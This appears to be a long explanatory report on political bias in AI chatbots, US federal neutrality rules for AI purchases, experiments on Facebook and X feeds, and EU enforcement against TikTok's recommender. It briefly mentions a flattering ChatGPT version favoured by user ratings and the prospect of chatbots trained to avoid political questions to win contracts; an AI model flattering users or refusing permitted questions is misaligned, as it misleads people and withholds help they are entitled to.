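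Even within a single country, a chatbot's measured political leaning can depend on the type of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models on Swiss politics. On a questionnaire that matches voters with parties, every model's answers were closer to the left than to the right, but the answers looked more centrist when the models were asked how to vote in actual referendums.

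The models' ranking can change again in longer conversations. In a benchmark on Brazil's 2026 election from the company Vetto, Grok 4.3 came first and Gemini 3.1 Pro last. Vetto's criteria include whether a chatbot holds its position under pressure and avoids echoing an angry user, which a single 30-word answer can't show. One company's benchmark is weak evidence, but it gives reason to doubt that Gemini's good results would carry over to every setting.

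### Neutrality, accuracy or choice

The best argument for neutrality is the scale of chatbots' influence. The UK AI Security Institute found that a single conversation with a model can shift political opinions by several points. A handful of companies now answer questions for a large part of the electorate, so if their models all lean the same way, the shifts add up. Newspaper readers usually know their paper's politics and can buy another, whereas chatbot users can't easily see the assumptions behind an answer. People of all parties also seem to want neutral answers.

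Hall points out that neutrality tends to favour the status quo, because an answer that balances existing views leaves less room for new ones. Neutrality also produces silly answers when one side has no serious case. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had done more harm to society, and Gemini left the decision to the individual. Google soon fixed that, but in the *Post*'s test Gemini still presented both sides on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. A scoring system that rewards presenting both sides would give Gemini a higher score for this answer.

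People who put accuracy first would have a chatbot state a well-supported conclusion even if one party dislikes it. They can also point to problems other than slant. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, and in nearly 52% of Grok's. A voter who gets the wrong polling date is worse off than one who gets a slightly liberal summary of tax policy. But someone has to decide which questions the evidence has settled, and a company could present its own politics as fact. Users may also see a plain statement of fact as biased, a possibility Hall's team plans to study.

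Letting users choose would avoid imposing one answer on everyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the default should be as neutral as possible, but that personalisation was the real solution because people mean different things by "neutral". OpenAI says its current settings change how ChatGPT communicates without changing the facts, which gives users a modest degree of choice. Separate liberal and conservative chatbots would offer more choice, but they might tell people only what they already believe.

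People who choose a chatbot for its political slant may not get that slant. The social network Gab says it built its chatbot Arya on Christian values and conservative principles, but in the *Post*'s test Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Letting users choose a slant would therefore still require audits to check that each chatbot matches its stated slant.

Hall's compromise seems the most workable of these positions. The model would be balanced on questions of value and give firm answers where the evidence is overwhelming, and the company would publish how it tells the two apart. An auditor could then test whether the model follows that published account, even while people argue over which questions belong in each group. Public consultation might help the company decide.

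### Neutrality as a contract term

In July 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires answers to be accurate, objective and clear about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

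The order isn't entirely neutral. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order's targets include "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which many Democrats would not regard as bias. Anthropic published its test four months after the order, and Fortune (2025) reported on the test in the context of the administration's growing campaign against "woke AI".

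Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, turned the order into purchasing rules that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires new contracts for language models to include terms on both principles. Agencies should add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend one. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report biased outputs. A May letter from the Department of Energy (2026) on how it buys AI describes the principles as something agencies must enforce.

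Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to complain about biased outputs, and a model, system or data card. An agency that wants more can ask for the vendor's own bias tests, and the guidance gives pairs of political prompts as an example. It can also ask about system prompts, content filters, training abroad and any changes made to satisfy another government's rules. Agencies should generally avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

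Under the guidance, agencies should make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which helps them end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. But the guidance sets no passing score and requires no outside test. A vendor could submit Anthropic's measure, OpenAI's or one of its own, and the agency would have to judge the result. The survey of Americans would be poor evidence of a breach of the neutrality principle, because the order forbids *intentional* bias. Westwood and colleagues told Fox Business in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they measure how users perceive a model, not what its maker intended.

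The guidance also doesn't explain what an agency should do when the two principles conflict, such as when users see an accurate answer as partisan. It lets agencies take context into account, and says that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

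From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed American broadcast stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said that many stations responded by avoiding controversy. A company worried about a federal contract could similarly train its chatbot to avoid politics. Anthropic and OpenAI both count refusals, so their tests could reveal this, but the federal guidance doesn't require agencies to ask for the results.

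## Experiments on Facebook's and X's feeds

Anyone can ask a chatbot a list of political questions and compare the answers. Social media feeds are harder to test, because each user sees a different one, and normally only the platform can look at them all or change the software that orders them. Researchers who want to know how a feed affects people's opinions need either the company's permission or a method that doesn't require it.

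Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters. The usual tool is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). An American who gives her own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a team of outside academics experiment on users who had agreed to take part. The first four papers came out in July 2023. The academics were the lead authors and had the final say over the analysis and the text. They registered their plans before any data was available, so neither side could pick a convenient measure after seeing the results. Meta could not block a result, and the academics took no money from the company. But Meta paid for the research, supplied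 some of the co-authors and kept the raw data on individual users.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some participants got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. They spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though uncivil language became less common in their Facebook feeds. The chronological feed did not measurably change their affective polarisation, their views on issues or their political knowledge.

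Another experiment tested the theory that feeds act as echo chambers, which make people more extreme by showing them mostly their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured what all 231 million monthly adult users in the United States saw. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics, and the researchers rated pages and groups by the politics of their audiences. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side. Politics made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

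Nyhan and colleagues then recruited 23,377 users and, for about half of them, moved like-minded sources down the feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. On a typical day, this group saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes they had registered in advance, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. None of their 272 subgroup comparisons showed an effect after correction for the number of tests.

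However, the change also removed nonpolitical posts, such as a conservative cousin's holiday photos from a conservative user's feed. Uncivil content fell only from 3.15% of views to 2.81%, and people were more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained.

In a third experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. This cut political news by more than half, according to the press service Scimex, and left participants knowing less about the news but no less polarised.

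### How much the null results rule out

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to the evidence that there was little reason to think Meta's platforms "alone cause harmful affective polarization". Hardly anyone had claimed that the platforms were the only cause. The experiments also tested the much narrower effect of changing a few thousand existing users' feeds for a few weeks.

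In a statistical critique, Cunningham (2023) calculated that all three feed experiments would have missed an effect on affective polarisation smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations. American affective polarisation grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or 0.0275 a year, and participants had used their new feeds for an average of six weeks when they answered the surveys. If a feed had been increasing polarisation at that yearly rate, and changing the feed reversed the effect equally fast, six weeks would reduce polarisation by about 0.003 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of the smallest effect the experiments could detect.

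Each participant's friends, relatives and favourite television channels also stayed the same. Cunningham's rough guess is that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. But he doubts that social media is the main cause of American polarisation, which had been growing for 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, polarisation grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online, and other countries with the same platforms show no consistent rise.

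So the null results are decent evidence that a short-term change to Facebook's feed won't ease political tensions during an election, but they provide little evidence about how years of using Facebook affect people.

### The emergency changes to Facebook

Another problem with the chronological-feed experiment was that the control group's feed changed partway through, which Guess and colleagues did not report. They had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's normal feed, which the control group saw, than in the chronological one. This made Facebook's algorithm look protective. A year after publication, outside researchers Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud.

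Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in the months after the election. If a drop of that size had affected only the control group, and had lasted throughout the experiment, the ordinary gap between the two feeds would have been about 22% rather than 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the emergency measures began partway through the experiment. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

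Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That fairly answers the complaint that Facebook has changed its feed since the study, but not the complaint that Facebook changed it during the study. The second problem is worse because readers had no way to know which version of the feed the control group was seeing.

The objection applies more directly to what people saw than to what they believed, so it doesn't overturn the null result on polarisation. But registering plans in advance only partly protects academics if the company can alter the comparison without registering anything. The public still doesn't know exactly when Meta made most of the 63 changes or what each one did.

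The clean-up also makes it harder to interpret a later experiment from the same project, published in *Science Advances* in July 2026. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu explains that the team removed posts by repeat spreaders of falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users for three months. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes changed on either platform. On Facebook, however, Meta had already cleaned up the feeds, and the experiment removed only about three of every 250 posts a day.

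The team could count a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice. The finding that exposure was rare therefore applies only to these sources, whose content made up a median of 1.1% of what Facebook users saw. Exposure was also uneven, with 23% of users receiving nearly 80% of this material. Nobody can now repeat the experiment in the United States because Meta ended its fact-checking programme there in April 2025.

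### Independence by permission

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as having had full operational and intellectual independence. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's official observer. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read the team's emails and drafts. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

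In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner explained that academics who work with platforms often become temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data. The academics in this partnership refused, to stay financially independent of Meta. They gave up that access and instead had to check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

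Meta could also refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It let the academics test a chronological order or remove reshares, but not design and test new kinds of feed, such as one meant to reduce hostility.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one incident that fits that description, a team asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood the answer to be no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

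The order of publication is similarly ambiguous. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to show large effects. Early headlines then suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. But the experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to publish in a leading journal, so most researchers would probably have made the same choice.

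None of this is evidence that Meta falsified a result. Meta had less need to, because it influenced which questions the academics could ask and the order in which their findings became public.

### Reordering X without X's help

*Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* compares these partnerships with industry-funded research on drugs, tobacco and food. Academics in those fields can often produce their own data, but social media companies control nearly all the data from their platforms. A browser extension, a small program that people add to their browser, avoids part of this problem because it can change the page a participant sees without changing anything on the platform's computers.

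In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder participants' feeds on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US presidential campaign. When a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. If a post expressed at least four of them, the server could move it down. The reordered feed reached the participant about three seconds later.

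The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days. For the next week, those who were not in a control group saw an altered feed with either fewer or more of the hostile posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed nothing from anyone's feed because they were wary of censorship. A user who scrolled far enough would still reach the demoted posts.

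The team's 2024 manuscript, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that, the day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did. People who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than their control group. The margins of error are wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming), so the true effects could be much smaller or nearly twice as large.

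Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of change in American polarisation. This comparison does not show that a week with a less hostile feed undoes three years of hostility, because the researchers did not test whether the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness that they detected while people were scrolling had disappeared by the final survey.

The first group's exposure to hostile posts fell by 91%, while the second group's rose by only 23%, yet the two effects were about the same size. This hints that it takes a smaller change in exposure to cool people's feelings than to warm them, though the margins of error are wide. That would fit a warning from Nyhan and colleagues that increasing like-minded content might do more harm than reducing it does good. They had tested only a reduction, for ethical reasons.

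The X experiment probably found an effect where the Meta experiments didn't because it was more targeted. It demoted only hostile political posts, and it included only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. On average, about a third of what participants saw was political, so the result applies more to heavy consumers of politics on X than to ordinary Facebook users.

### A longer test on three platforms

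In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. They tested five new ways of ordering a feed, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers. Meta had not allowed new designs of this kind. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

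With the five combined, affective polarisation among the 9,386 participants fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. The gap between their feelings for the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

A fall of 0.027 is statistically significant in this study, but an estimate of that size would have counted as no measurable effect in the Meta experiments. The two projects used somewhat different measures, so their estimates aren't precisely comparable, but their results differ much less than headlines such as "Facebook doesn't polarise" and "new algorithm reduces polarisation" would suggest. In both, changing the feed altered people's feelings about the other party very little, if at all. Whether such a small effect is worthwhile depends on how many people experience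 it and for how long.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people would adapt their posts to what the ranking rewarded. This is plausible, but experiments on scattered volunteers can't confirm it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one and paid them to use it for seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. In 2023 X let users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers needed neither X's permission nor an extension.

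About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and the rest the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives these effects in percentage points, relative to similar users who kept the same feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
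| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Chance could easily explain every figure in the last column, but probably not those in the middle one. The comparison for switching off included about three times as many people, so the difference isn't due to a lack of data on switching off.

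Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts that people followed. X's algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organisations. Someone who discovers and follows a conservative activist through the algorithmic feed will still see that activist's posts after switching back to the chronological feed, because it shows everyone they follow. Consistent with this, the researchers found that after people had tried the algorithm, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

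An effect can therefore persist after its cause is gone, so an auditor who switches off a feature and sees no change cannot conclude that the feature did nothing. Guess and colleagues' experiment with the chronological feed was this kind of test, and its participants were people many of whom had used Facebook for years. To find out whether an algorithm changes people, an auditor would need to study people who had not yet used it, such as new users, or find a company willing to introduce a feature to a random half of its users first. Removing a harmful feature may also fail to repair the harm.

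The asymmetry may have another explanation. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may have been more open to influence in ways the survey did not capture. The researchers still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge they can't rule out differences in personality.

The experiment also shows that a study's conclusion can depend on which outcome it measures. Like the Meta team, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, whichever feed people switched to. If they had measured only that, they would have reported that X's algorithm had no political effect. The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents. The results are for X as it was in the summer of 2023, a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump.

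### What people click on and what they want

The algorithm that shifted opinion on X also kept people using X. A platform could defend such an algorithm by arguing that users who spend more time with a feed may prefer it. Economists call a preference inferred from behavior a revealed preference, in contrast to a stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) compares Twitter's engagement-based algorithm, which favours posts likely to get clicks, likes and replies, with a chronological feed. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. But when the researchers asked users about individual tweets, they found that the algorithm was not serving users' stated preferences, particularly on politics. It also amplified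 emotionally charged tweets more than users' choice of accounts to follow would explain.

User ratings similarly misled OpenAI about the flattering version of ChatGPT, though in that case people had at least said they liked the replies.

Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by users' stated preferences might show people more content that reinforced what they already believed. Someone who asks for less anger may mean less anger from the other side. A platform would then be respecting its users' wishes while making their feeds more one-sided, and an auditor would have to know whether the standard was meant to protect users' wishes or the balance of their feeds.

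A company can also improve its feed without losing its audience. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the new rankings reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2, but increased use of X by 0.32. Across the three platforms, participants reported slightly worse experiences. A rise or fall in time spent is a poor guide to whether people are content.

### What each kind of access hides

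Only Meta could have shown what 231 million people saw, or altered feeds on phones as well as computers. Data from a group of volunteers would not have revealed that most of the content from known spreaders of falsehoods went to 23% of Facebook users. But the academics had to rely on Meta's software to classify users as conservative and posts as uncivil, and on Meta to tell them what else had changed.

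Researchers who work without permission can choose their own questions and share their evidence. Piccardi and colleagues have posted their data and code publicly. But such researchers see less of the platform. Piccardi and colleagues could not see all of X's posts, so to show people more hostile ones they had to borrow from other participants' feeds. Extensions also don't cover the phone apps, and people drop out. Stray and colleagues analysed 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed theirs, and received only 3,739 responses to the final survey. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used.

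A platform can change its algorithm partway through a study even when the researchers work independently. X could have done so in 2023 without the researchers noticing, as Meta did in 2020. An extension can record what appeared on the screen, but only the company's own records would show why it appeared. Outsiders without the company's permission need a legal right to see those records, such as the one in the European Union's Digital Services Act.

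## TikTok's feed under the European Union's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to some of the data that platforms hold. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess their own risks, pay for an outside audit and publish the results every year. TikTok is one of these services. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for them, has now added ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), so OpenAI will have to meet the same yearly requirements.

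TikTok's "For You" feed is an endless stream of short videos that a recommender system picks for each user. Critics worry that it can draw vulnerable people into watching one harmful subject over and over. TikTok rated this risk as medium after accounting for its safeguards. Its auditor had earlier declined to say whether the company was assessing such risks properly, and in November 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok was failing to do so.

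### The yearly cycle

The Act's central term is systemic risk, meaning a society-wide harm that arises from how a very large service is designed or used.

| Article | Who acts | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | The platform | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | The platform | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
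| 37 | An outside auditor, at the platform's expense | Check every year whether the platform meets its duties |
| 40 | The platform | Give qualifying researchers access to data for studying systemic risks |
| 42 | The platform | Publish the risk assessment, the audit report and its response to the audit |

The Commission can investigate at any point and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

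The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that, to meet Articles 34 and 35, platforms must address risks from the design of their services as well as remove illegal videos. These include risks to public health and civic debate. The Act's preamble warns against practices that manipulate users or distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. A feed's influence on its users can therefore count as a systemic risk, but the Act does not specify how to measure that influence.

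TikTok Lite Rewards gave people points for activities such as watching videos. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU, and Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, uses it as an example of what can happen when a platform overlooks the pre-launch assessment.

In October 2025 the Commission also provisionally found TikTok in breach of its duty to let researchers study public data. If that finding is right, TikTok was obstructing some of the people best placed to test its feed.

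### How TikTok rated the risk

A rabbit hole is a stream of recommendations that narrows as someone keeps watching. Suppose a girl watches two dieting videos to the end. The system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more. She watches some of those, and within a week dieting videos take up much of her feed, though each one may comply with TikTok's rules.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) goes through the reasoning in TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. In the assessment, TikTok accepts that its recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their wellbeing even when no video breaks a rule. The company calls this "concentrated content".

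The company then rates the risk before and after its safeguards. It judged harm to be likely and its severity to be medium-high, which gave an "inherent" risk of medium-high. It rated the "residual" risk, which remains after safeguards, as medium.

The main safeguard is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending similar videos in a row when their theme is acceptable once but may become a problem in bulk. But to support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion works on videos that TikTok leaves up, so removals aren't evidence of whether it succeeds. TikTok could delete every video that encourages self-harm and still show a teenager forty permitted videos about sadness in a row.

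TikTok also gave a single set of ratings, covering both adults and minors, to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which includes long hours of use, concentrated content, comparing oneself with others and dangerous challenges. Better policing of dangerous challenges could lower the category's rating even if the feed had become more repetitive.

TikTok also does not say how much repetition it tolerates. It says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", so an auditor has no limit to check.

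TikTok writes that risks for adults may come from "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". That is probably true, but Article 34 requires TikTok to assess how the design of its recommender system contributes. Isola finds little in the assessment about what TikTok shows people after a first video, such as how often similar videos follow or whether the videos become more extreme.

TikTok counts how many people adopt the tools that users control themselves, but does not measure whether those tools help. The 2026 assessment's figure for AI-generated videos is similarly limited. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but that it is unclear how much of the AI-generated material this covers.

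The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compares Meta's and TikTok's EU risk assessments with internal documents that emerged in American lawsuits. Both companies had studied how recommender systems and notifications prolong use and create risks for minors, but their EU assessments dealt mainly with harmful content. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional feature for taking breaks.

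### The auditor's missing opinion

An auditor ought to notice when a company's evidence doesn't match its safeguard. TikTok used one of the big accountancy firms for its first audit, published in 2024. (Deloitte, EY and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits that year.) On Articles 34 and 35, the firm issued a "disclaimer of opinion", which means it reached no conclusion.

This was because the Commission had opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes all three firms, had advised auditors that they should often withhold a conclusion on duties the Commission is already investigating. AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram also received disclaimers on the same two articles.

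TikTok kept the same auditor for the 2025 round. The first disclaimer left the public with only TikTok's own account of whether it was assessing and reducing its risks properly, although it was not a finding of wrongdoing.

### What the Commission found

The Commission has issued five sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, on advertising (May 2025), researchers' access to data (October 2025), addictive design (February 2026), minors' accounts (July 2026) and rabbit holes (November 2026). The advertising case ended in December 2025, when the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that the deadlines for meeting them range from two to twelve months.

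The February findings cover infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These measures are better evidence than removals because they describe what users do, and TikTok could collect them from its own records.

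The Commission also thought the existing safeguards were weak because people can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders, and parental controls take time and skill to set up. It wanted TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system. TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

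The November findings are about what the feed recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November, describes the harm as endless, repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. Officials preliminarily concluded that TikTok had neither assessed this risk adequately nor taken effective measures against it.

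*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Investigators obtained internal documents and data, and worked with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design to analyse about 20,000 videos. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including the "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" trends. One official said the investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

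According to the Commission, dispersion does not reduce repetition enough, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The taps lose their effect because the system gives more weight to viewing time than to what users say they want to see less of. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

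Research on Twitter's feed found a similar gap between what people clicked on and what they wanted, which is a reason to rely on stated preferences. But someone with an eating disorder may explicitly ask for dieting videos, so a feed without the viewing-time signal would need the same tests as the present one.

TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). The company can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. Outsiders can't check the evidence as easily, because officials are keeping their specific testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming the tests. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what the tests measure and keep the choice of subjects and accounts secret until the tests are over.

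By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a final decision on rabbit holes. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. The maximum fine on that amount would be about $11 billion. In Germany, Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that TikTok has so far escaped far-reaching consequences, and argues that the Commission could already intervene.

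Under the Act, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, and AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. But it took more than two and a half years after opening the TikTok investigation to reach even a provisional view on rabbit holes. TikTok could change its recommender system many times in that period, so a final decision may describe a feed that no longer exists.

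### How to test a feed for rabbit holes

Isola argues that an effective safeguard should reduce how often and for how long people receive recommendations that become harmful through repetition. An auditor has to record what the feed shows to check whether a safeguard does this.

One way to audit the feed is to create automated accounts, often called sock puppets, that follow a script. An account might watch every dieting video to the end and skip everything else after two seconds. The auditor can run hundreds of accounts that differ in only one respect, so any consistent difference between their feeds should come from that respect. But no real person behaves exactly like the script, and a platform that detects the accounts can treat them differently from real users.

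Researchers can also ask people to donate their viewing histories, which EU residents have a legal right to request from a platform. These histories show what people saw, including on their phones, which browser extensions don't cover. But as with donated chats, the volunteers are rarely typical users.

An auditor with access to TikTok's own records can draw a random sample of all users. The auditor should choose the accounts and dates, because TikTok could otherwise pick ones that make its feed look better.

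In an invented example, an auditor sets up 600 automated accounts. Of these, 200 watch 20 cooking videos each, and the other 400 watch 20 dieting videos each. TikTok switches dispersion off for 200 of the dieting accounts. Every account then scrolls through 200 recommendations, spending the same time on each. Reviewers who don't know which account is which count the dieting videos among the recommendations.

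| What the account watched | Dieting videos per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 |
| Dieting, with dispersion off | 24 |
| Dieting, with dispersion on | 18 |

Watching dieting videos added 21 per 100 without dispersion and 15 with it, so dispersion cut the increase by about 29%. Whether that is good enough depends on the standard. If TikTok had promised in advance to keep the increase below 10 per 100, it would have failed, no matter how many other videos it had removed.

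The auditor could test the "not interested" button in the same way, by tapping it and counting again after an hour, a day and a week. If the Commission is right that the effect wears off, a test that stopped after an hour would make the button look much more effective than it is.

The number of accounts matters more than the number of videos, because recommendations to the same account resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the total number of videos by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of videos per account, and *ρ* measures how similar videos from the same account are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical).

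Suppose *ρ* is 0.2. If 20,000 videos came from 100 accounts, with 200 from each, they would provide about as much information as 490 independent videos. If they came from 1,000 accounts, with 20 from each, they would provide about as much as 4,200. The number of videos in the Commission's investigation, 20,000, therefore doesn't show by itself how strong the evidence is.

Averages can mislead here too. If nine of ten teenagers see two dieting videos in every 100 and the tenth sees 82, the average is 10. An auditor might accept that figure, even though most of the tenth teenager's feed is dieting videos. Auditors should also report how many users exceed a high level, such as 50 in 100.

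All of this measures exposure, not harm. Many people can watch dozens of dieting videos without ill effect. To measure harm, researchers would need to compare the wellbeing of people who saw more of these videos with that of people who saw fewer, which raises ethical problems when the subjects are teenagers.

TikTok may already have some of the evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, an American boy who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. He had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide. His death alone can't show whether the changes would have helped him, but comparing millions of users who had the safeguard with millions who didn't could show whether it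 reduced repetition. That comparison would be far better evidence for a residual rating than removals.

If a company expects a safeguard to work, withholding it from children for the sake of a comparison is hard to justify. The company could get much of the same evidence by introducing the safeguard to everyone in random order over a few weeks.

### Opinions on all the platforms

Auditors give one of three opinions on each duty (positive, positive with comments, or negative) and an overall opinion on the platform. A negative opinion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative.

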